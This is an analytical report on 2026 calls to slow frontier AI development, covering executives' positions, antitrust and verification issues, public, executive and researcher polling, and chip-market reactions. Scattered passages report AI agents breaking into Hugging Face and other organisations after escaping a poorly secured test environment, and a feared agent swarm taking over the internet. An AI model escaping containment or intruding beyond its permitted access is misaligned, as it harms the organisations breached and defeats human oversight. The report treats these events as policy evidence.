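Amodei described several levels of international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments could then agree to test models before release, then to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and finally to a full pause. He argued that the speed limit would give up little strategic advantage if it slowed RSI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

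### What the others agreed to

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, though he welcomed a federal framework. He accepted Amodei's first step and the general aim, but no particular limit on OpenAI's progress.

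Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. xAI was behind Anthropic, so he could have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, but Anthropic was also a major customer for his data-centre capacity. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Many articles said that all of them had endorsed Amodei's plan, but only Altman had publicly committed his company to any of it.

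### China, incumbents and the law

Trump called the fear that AI could destroy the world a "hoax" and said that the argument for a slowdown helped China and his political opponents (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told him by phone from a conference stage, "We're not going to let that happen, sir" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to train models, so Huang also had a commercial interest in the pace of AI development.

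Amodei wanted to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and stopping its developers from learning from American models' outputs. But the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, so these measures may not gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related objection using a game-theory model by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four variables: the gap between two rivals, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Their values determine whether both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the other side races to catch up. In the last case, the model suggests that the side behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of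 a catastrophe, rather than when it runs short of chips. This is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with China, which the article says Amodei's essay barely discusses.

A speed limit would also be hard to verify. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties capped, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one running an existing model. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference. China would have to let evaluators in too, but its state-run newspaper *Global Times* treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

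Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed letting the leading laboratories negotiate the limits. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Amodei had answered a similar complaint in an August post, reproduced by The Code, saying that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hurt the leaders' business because it would slow the very best models but not those catching up. In September, however, he wrote that coordination would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are consistent if he meant that no leader would lose ground to another, but Dorsey objected to roughly that arrangement. His complaint would be much weaker if a legislature set the limits and smaller companies had a say.

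Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" that could serve both safety and commercial strategy. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could use such a strategy by accepting a costly rule, then asking the government to impose it on competitors who can less easily afford it. But Arora warned that coordination could raise compliance costs and give open-source AI an advantage. If that warning was right, pacing would be a poor way for Anthropic to protect its business.

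David Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the AI industry should not decide how to regulate itself, though he does not dispute that Amodei was sincere. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they may be reluctant to criticise the company.

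In June Amodei asked for government power to block dangerous models, and in September he wrote that regulating every American frontier company would be the most effective way to pace AI. Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants society to trust the industry to regulate itself. But until such a law exists, Karpf's worry about the evaluators still seems right. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the article notes that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership.

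The companies also faced a legal problem. A joint limit on how fast their products improve could look like an agreement to compete less, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss such limits. A law that set the same limit for every company would make an agreement unnecessary. Without a waiver or a law, each company could still slow down alone, but they had all said competition prevented this.

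### Why the executives changed their position

If commercial interest explains the change, the executives should have asked others to give up more than they offered to give up themselves. This fits Anthropic fairly well. Its offer in June depended on its competitors, in September it committed to evaluators but not to a slower pace, and, as Karpf points out, it did not delay its share listing. Still, accepting embedded evaluators is a real sacrifice, because they may publish bad news and see confidential work. Altman said OpenAI would not go public until 2027, calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment", and said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. Such statements would be unlikely to attract investors, and several large AI stocks fell after Amodei's essay.

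The laws the companies support are a better test of commercial interest. Anthropic backed a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which counts against the idea that it wants to crush startups. But its most serious competitors are OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers. Commercial interest will be a poor explanation if Anthropic supports a bill that slows its own best model while letting those competitors catch up, but Dorsey and Arora will look right if it supports only bills that keep the companies in their current positions.

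If pressure from staff and the public drove the commitments, the companies where employees protested most should have made the strongest ones. Anthropic did have the largest share of signatories and promise the most, OpenAI came next, and Google's response was the vaguest. But Amodei signed the petition himself, and employees may be more willing to sign when their chief executive has. Pressure also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's offer in June, which came before the petition and Coxon's resignation.

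Coxon may well have affected the timing of the September essay, which came four days after he resigned, but Berkowitz wrote that the essay was not necessarily a direct response. Dated drafts, or records of when Anthropic began discussing embedded evaluators with METR, could settle whether he did. If the plan was nearly finished in August, Coxon could at most have hurried its publication.

If new evidence of danger drove the executives, they should have changed their behaviour soon after learning of it, even when this was costly and competitors did nothing. Altman's behaviour fits this best. He first spoke publicly of pacing a week after disclosing the break-in, which he said was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In August, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and it did not wait for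 Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic's June offer also followed its own findings about how much of its work Claude was doing. Musk's behaviour fits worst, since he cited no new evidence when he agreed with Amodei.

If executives are calling for a slower pace because of the danger, they should also keep doing so once the news has moved on. Amodei did so in a second essay, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December. He proposed legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. What he asks for after Anthropic's shares have traded for a year will be more informative, because he will no longer have a listing to promote.

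The executives may have misread the new evidence, even if their concern is sincere. Il Foglio notes that Amodei never explained his estimate of 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet. The newspaper suggests that better-isolated tests, quick incident reports and legal liability might be enough to stop another escape. These measures would have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents got out of a poorly secured test environment. They would do less about Amodei's other concern, that AI research was speeding up.

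Executives who had kept accelerating since 2023 began calling for a slower pace in the summer of 2026, and new evidence seems the best explanation. Commercial interest helps explain why they made so much of the proposed slowdown conditional on what their competitors did. Public opinion probably mattered least, because voters had generally wanted slower AI for several years already. The outcry in September could have hurried Amodei, but he had been discussing the same dangers since June.

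## Voters and business leaders on the pace of AI, March to November 2026

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before Amodei called for a slower pace in a September 2026 essay. After that, pollsters increasingly asked what companies should do about it, and the answers depended heavily on whether the question was about a slowdown, a pause or a stop.

### March to August

In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a Fox News poll in January, 59% said it was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

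In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said it was. This doesn't show whether they wanted that pace, since people can be pleased by faster progress than they expected. A more useful result from Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. That rise is much too large to be chance.

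The share saying "too fast" was highest in May, at 71%, while 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). About three weeks later, 65% said "too quickly" when the same pollster asked a similar question (YouGov, 2026).

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation, which is related to pace but distinct from it, since a person may want privacy rules and have no view on how fast AI should develop. In February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July 68% did. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1, so the true change could be zero. The same people's opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points, so the survey would probably have detected a large change in views on regulation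 had there been one.

General unease about AI was also fairly steady. In June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people over 30, most of the rise came in the first two years after 2021. Concern among younger adults kept climbing, reaching 55%.

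### After the September warnings

The first relevant September poll came out on the 9th, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Most or all of them must have answered before they could have heard about Coxon's resignation, and all of them answered before Amodei's essay. The question combined the pause and the ban, so it is unclear how many of the 68% would have supported only one of them.

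Four more polls followed within about two weeks of the essay. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Poll and dates (2026) | Sample | Type of sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Random phone numbers | Is AI developing faster than you expected? | 51% faster, 38% as expected, 8% not as fast |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing? | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slow |
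| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | A similar question | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March and 16 June–19 July | 1,330, then 1,320 adults | Probability panel | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Online | Pause because AI is good enough now, or continue for significant benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
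| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Opt-in panel | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most for slowing, not stopping |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Random phone numbers | Which of four courses should American AI companies take? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Probability panel | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

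The wording in the table is shortened, except in the May poll.

The people polled gave quite different reasons for their views. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. A Republican in Albuquerque worried that AI would make people lazy, but said that "the speed doesn't really bother me". The Los Angeles Times reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

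### Why 71% and 64% do not establish a fall

Comparing the May and late September figures might suggest that fewer people thought AI was moving too fast by September. Such a decline would be surprising, because the heads of the leading AI companies were making widely reported calls for a slowdown at the time.

The 7-point gap is larger than the margin of error, about 5 points, for a difference between two such polls, so chance is not the main problem with this comparison. But that margin applies only to two random samples answering the same question. According to its method notes, YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, whereas AP-NORC uses a probability panel. YouGov also interviewed only citizens.

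YouGov's own two polls show how much the answer options matter. The first one printed no "not sure" option, and its three answers add up to 100%. In the second, the three answers add up to only 88%. If we leave out the people who gave none of those three answers, the share saying AI was too fast becomes

$$\frac{65}{65 + 22 + 1} \approx 74\%$$

which is higher than the 71% three weeks before. So the same two polls can show a six-point fall or a three-point rise.

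The gap between the May poll and AP-NORC's September poll, in which 64% thought AI was moving too fast, is almost entirely due to the share who thought it was moving too slowly, which was 2% in May and 8% in September. In both polls, 27% thought the pace was about right. Undecided people don't explain the gap, because AP-NORC's answers add up to 99%. AP-NORC may have reached more enthusiasts, or a few more people may have become impatient.

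Opinion may really have changed between the two polls, because almost all of the difference is among Republicans. In May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC later found that 76% of Democrats said so, but only 54% of Republicans. A difference in wording or recruitment would probably have affected both parties. Trump had called the danger a hoax between the two polls, and some Republicans may well have followed him. But Annenberg had already found a similar party gap on a related question in June and July, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC would have to ask its question again to show whether Republicans' views are changing.

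Quinnipiac's polls offer the best available comparison of views before and after the September warnings, because Quinnipiac asked the same question in the same way both times. In March 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, and at the end of September 53% did. The warnings don't seem to have changed that judgement much, though the question wasn't about the pace of AI.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

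People who say AI is moving too fast may want anything from slightly slower releases to a complete stop. In September, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four courses of action. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Politico's pollster, Public First, didn't offer slowing down as an option. Respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. If respondents in the two polls held similar views, and everyone who would choose "stop" would also choose "pause", then the other 18 points came mainly from people who would have preferred a slowdown. Those people would make up well over a third of the slowdown group. The rest of that group presumably chose to continue or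 said they didn't know.

This is why both a campaigner for a pause and an AI company can claim public support. The campaigner can point to 48% against 31%, and the company can say that 70% of the public did not choose to stop. Both claims are true, but the second leaves out that most of those 70% wanted companies to go slower. CBS News also found that people preferred slowing to stopping, and its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that competition with China and hopes for medicine were part of their thinking.

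Public First's question also covered more than whether to pause. The pausing option included the idea that AI is already good enough, and the continuing option mentioned significant benefits, so neither fully suited someone who thinks today's models are mediocre but dangerous. This may partly explain the large "don't know" share. That share was only 16% among Trump's 2024 voters and 13% among Kamala Harris's, so people who voted for neither must have answered "don't know" much more often.

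Support for a pause rose to 68% when Data for Progress described a bill that would end the pause once a regulator had set rules. Support for slowing down is highest when the slowdown is only a side effect. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Respondents may have thought mainly about the standards and hardly at all about the delay.

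Few people want AI to move faster. In every poll from January to September that offered the answer, between 1% and 8% said AI was moving too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys about AI in general. The wording changed the size of each group a lot. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. But all five surveys found more people with a negative view than a positive one. The comparison supports the claim that Americans are wary of AI, but it doesn't show how many want a pause, because it covers feelings about AI and not its speed.

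### The risk to human survival

Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. In Public First's poll the same month, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

YouGov's poll that ended on 1 June had found much less alarm. It showed people a statement adapted from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. Concern probably rose over the summer, with the break-in at Hugging Face and then Coxon's resignation, but these numbers don't prove it, because the polls asked different questions. A person who puts the risk at one in ten should be concerned, could reasonably call the risk moderate, and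 should still disagree that everyone will certainly die.

In Public First's American sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw that risk and did not choose one. Some of them may think a pause would only help China. Others may not have meant "destroy humanity" very literally. It's hard to believe that all of the 17% who called destruction almost certain have taken in what that would mean.

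When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Restricting access to a model would help more with human misuse, while the risk from autonomous agents is a reason to slow the model's development.

### Other countries

Public First asked its question about a pause to more than two thousand people in each of six countries. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with France, Spain, Canada and the United States in between, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. The stated margin of error was 2.2 points in each country (*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026), so the gap between Germany and Britain is probably real, but most of the other gaps are too small to interpret.

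Americans were no more in favor of a pause than people in the other five countries, although more of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The American figure was 17% and the six-country average was 12%, so the other five must have averaged about 11%.

In several of the countries, most people said it was acceptable to fall behind other countries in AI if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. Most of these countries would give up little by accepting this, since almost none of the leading developers are European. In the United States, which is ahead, nearly half of Trump's voters said the country should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

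These six are rich Western countries, and people elsewhere may well feel differently. Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has polled, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). Gallup found more fear in wealthy countries. Neither pollster's international question was about pace, so the results don't show whether most people in India or Brazil want AI to slow down.

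### The executives at Yale's September meeting

In the week that Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, the Yale School of Management held a private meeting of dozens of senior executives in Washington. In an anonymous poll at the meeting, 93% said Trump was wrong to dismiss the risk of catastrophe, and 88% thought he should raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China, whose president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House the following week. About three-quarters expected him not to push for shared limits. The Wall Street Journal reported these results, and the Indonesian site jabarpos.id relayed them.

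Many attendees run companies outside Silicon Valley. They included the chief executives of the toolmaker Snap-on, Motorola Solutions, the glassmaker Corning and the staffing company Kelly. Former vice president Mike Pence and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also attended.

The account of the poll does not give the number of people who voted. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40 took part, because no smaller group can produce both 93% and 88% after rounding. With exactly 40 voters, 37 would have rejected Trump's description and 3 would not have.

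Executives can reject the word "hoax" without being very afraid of AI, so the result can't show that they became more frightened after June 2023. At another of Jeffrey Sonnenfeld's meetings that month, 58% of executives said AI could never destroy humanity. Sonnenfeld, who also organised this meeting, said the general feeling was that the threat is real.

None of the reported questions was about whether AI should develop more slowly. The question about China comes closest, because safety guidelines shared with China could include limits on pace. They could equally cover only biological weapons or the testing of finished models. Chris Layden, Kelly's chief executive, said both AI's potential dangers and the risk of losing to China needed serious attention. An executive who holds both views might support a joint slowdown with China but oppose one by the United States alone.

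The vote was anonymous, which makes the answers more believable because many executives did not want to contradict the administration in public. But anonymity also limits what the poll could achieve, because a chief executive who will admit to being worried only in a secret ballot is unlikely to publicly demand that an AI supplier slow down.

### What AI researchers want

From 1 to 9 October, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI how fast frontier systems should develop. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 39.2% wanted development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. Sandle concludes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small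 group of safety campaigners.

The percentages suggest that 56 of 102 answers favored slowing or halting. Even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points, so the real share could be well under half. People who feel strongly about AI risk may also have been quicker to respond. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers want a slower pace, but not that most do.

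The researchers' views on recursive self-improvement (RSI) are more closely related to Amodei's argument. Of those surveyed, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human intervention, and another 21.4% expected this within two years. When asked whether a system that could do this might become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, a view that is compatible with wanting to take longer to get there.

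A much larger survey seems at first to give a different result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the few powerful voices in the public debate were representative. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies largely by hand. Existential risk was not the researchers' main worry, as the team explains in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

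But the question was only about people's greatest worry, and a researcher who worries most about disinformation or lost jobs may want a slowdown for that reason. In the Cybernews survey too, only 20.4% named AI with the wrong goals as the biggest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose effects on society, such as a few companies gaining too much power. In both surveys, most researchers' main worry was something other than AI turning against us, and only the smaller survey included a question about pace.

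### Whether using AI shows consent

More than a billion people use AI, and they must include many of those who want it to slow down. In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures in Mitchell's *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (2026). Other estimates vary with how use is defined. YouGov found in February that 63% had used AI but only 23% did so regularly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, and daily use rose from 14% to 21%.

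A defender of the present pace could argue that people's use of chatbots shows what they really want. People sometimes tell pollsters one thing and do another, and most people who use chatbots at home do so by choice. But if use showed consent to the pace of development, the heaviest users should want the least interference with it.

Annenberg's summer survey makes it possible to check this, at least for regulation:

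| AI use in the past month | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 13% |
| Light | 70% | 8% |
| Heavy | 63% | 6% |

Heavy users were somewhat less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but the 8-point gap is within the margin of error, which is about 9 points for groups this small. A clear majority of heavy users still thought the government had done too little. Few people in any group said it had done too much, and heavy users were the least likely to say so.

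Heavy users liked AI more, and 29% of them expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 9% of non-users. Using AI may have won them over, or people who already liked it may have used it more. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the two surveys became more positive.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an online survey of 5,154 adults, found that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Heavy users' more relaxed view of AI may therefore not come from understanding it better, which weakens the case for giving their opinion extra weight.

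Trends over time don't support the consent argument either. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose by 11 points. Across countries, more use seems to go with more fear. Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West", as reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, but it fits poorly with the view that use means approval.

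Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher in the AP-NORC story, regularly uses AI to create assignments. She is also frustrated that the government does not regulate the companies, and she worries about what AI will do to children. Using an existing model does not show whether a person thinks its developer should train a more powerful one next month. Use is reasonable evidence, though, that people find today's products helpful and would object to losing them, which may be part of why so many prefer slowing AI development to stopping it.

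### How much voters care

Pew found that 47% of adults had heard a lot about AI by June 2025, up from 26% in 2022. People's opinions seem fairly settled. Annenberg asked people twice about AI's effect on the country, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.64, almost the same as for their answers about how often they used AI (0.66). If people had made up their answers on the spot, the correlation would have been close to zero.

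None of these 2026 polls on pace measured how important AI is to people relative to other issues. A proper test would have people rank it against prices, immigration and health care. In 2023, less than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue.

Indirect evidence suggests that AI was only weakly connected to party politics. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said about the same, more than on any other issue (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). The gap between the parties was also narrowest on AI regulation, though still wide at 65 points.

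This had changed little by late September, when about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. Voters who want slower AI but see no difference between the parties have little reason to choose a candidate over the issue, however strongly they feel. That could change quickly if one party took a clear position, because a majority of the public already thinks AI is moving too fast.

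## Business leaders as customers and investors, 2026

At Yale's September meeting, 93% of the executives who voted said Trump was wrong to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe. Executives who believe this can have their companies buy less AI without saying anything in public, and investors who believe it can sell shares.

### What companies bought

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) reports that 44% said their organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The share reporting that AI had improved their organisation's earnings stayed at 37%. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and reported significant value from it.

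Many companies were evidently willing to expand their use of AI before seeing higher profits from it. One reason may be that 80% of respondents to McKinsey's survey thought AI had made them personally more productive. Money was a common constraint, and about 20% said operating costs limited their company's use of AI. At businesses with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27%. McKinsey finished the survey before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the figures don't reflect any reaction to the break-in.

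Anthropic, which sells mainly to developers and businesses, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so a nervous customer could often cut its bill quickly.

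Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion and then $17 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter mainly to the products. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic also disclosed that quarter that its models had broken into real organisations, so fear could have played a part. But if Mowshowitz is right, customers were mainly reacting to Anthropic falling behind its competitors.

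### The argument that companies are too slow

*The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents a commentary by Ryan McManus, who runs a firm that advises boards on AI. McManus argues that companies outside the frontier laboratories need to move faster on AI because their competitors will not wait. He blames the slow pace on a shortage of skilled people, caution and executives protecting themselves. In one survey he cites, 65% of directors of public companies called AI the top issue on their boards' agendas, but only 22% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed that their boards oversee it.

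McManus's position is compatible with Amodei's call for a slower pace, though the article opens by contrasting them. McManus wants companies to make better use of AI, which they could do while developers improve it more slowly, as Amodei wants. If most companies have yet to earn much from the models they already have, they might lose little for a while if new models improve more slowly.

McManus's main example also counts partly against him, because Ford lost time and money by adopting AI too fast. It installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford had to rehire experienced engineers to train the systems. After putting people back in the process, it later returned to the top of a leading ranking of vehicle quality.

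### What executives say about safety

Executives are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Quartz reports that in a survey by the non-profit JUST Capital, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public expected AI to do society more good than harm. The survey probably predates the break-ins of summer 2026, since Quartz doesn't mention them.

Majorities of executives, investors and the public named safety and security as top priorities, but investors and the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while most executives planned to spend 1% to 5%. The gap could be small or large, because an executive planning 5% and an investor wanting 6% would be counted in different ranges. The money is for safety at the company that uses the AI. It may pay for protecting customer records or checking a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't slow the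 training of the next model.

A second survey suggests that large companies are both careless and cautious about AI. Wakefield Research conducted it for an AI consultancy between 30 April and 12 May, polling 300 senior executives at American companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Nearly four in five said their organisations had shortened or overlooked testing to introduce AI more quickly. But 88% said concerns about governance, risk or ethics had led them to delay or stop an AI project that looked financially attractive.

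At least 66% of the executives must have reported both (78 + 88 − 100 = 66). The two answers are compatible because a large company may run hundreds of AI projects, and cancelling one would be enough for a yes. The survey shows that such caution is common, but not how much AI companies lost because of it.

The consultancy sells help with AI strategy, so it benefits if executives seem unsure of themselves. In the same survey, 74% admitted showing more confidence in their AI strategy than they felt, which is a reason to be careful with other surveys in which executives sound enthusiastic. Two-thirds also thought AI disruption might make their current business model unviable by 2029. Executives who believe that will find it hard to hold back from using AI, however much they worry about safety.

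### Why a cautious customer need not slow a developer

A bank might cancel a chatbot built on Claude because it could give customers bad advice, but still pay for all its programmers to use Claude. Anthropic would then keep the bank as a customer despite losing the chatbot project.

Even fairly widespread spending cuts by customers would have been hard to notice in 2026. If customers who provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue had halved their spending in the third quarter, revenue would have been 5% lower and would have grown by about 40% instead of 47%.

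A company can be cautious about AI without asking anyone to train frontier models more slowly. If it stops a project because the model makes mistakes, it will probably want a better model, which gives the developer a reason to hurry. If it finds AI too expensive, it may switch to a cheaper model, perhaps an open-weight one.

Developers also don't depend on this year's sales to pay for next year's model, so lost sales would have hurt them but not stopped the next training run. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it.

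Customers would have more influence if they bought only when the developer met a condition, such as letting outsiders test each model before release. A few very large buyers could do this more easily than thousands of small ones. Using less AI is a much weaker signal, because the developer cannot tell whether a customer is worried about AI or dissatisfied with the product.

### Chip shares after Amodei's essay

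On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, an index of 30 chip companies fell 5.86%, its worst day since 1 July. All 30 fell, and the chip industry lost more than $500 billion in market value, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026). The S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, fell only 0.48%.

Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in some of the biggest AI companies, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, were up that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slows, companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have, while companies that sell chips lose orders. Shares in two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, rose by more than 13%.

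These prices reflect who investors thought would gain or lose from a slowdown, not whether they wanted one. An investor who thinks slower AI would save lives still has a reason to sell Nvidia if they expect a slowdown to hurt it. Some investors expected a slowdown to help the industry's profits. In *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026), Billy Leung of Global X said a slowdown would help companies move from building things to earning money from them.

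Many doubted that the companies would slow down at all. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. The investor Gene Munster compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles per hour to 195, Asianet Newsable reports.

There was other bad news that day. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Chip shares had already fallen 14% since June. By Thursday, Intel was at its highest in more than two months and AMD was approaching its record, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. Amodei and Altman had not withdrawn any of their statements. Investors may have decided that a slowdown was unlikely or harmless, or interest rates may have mattered more from the start.

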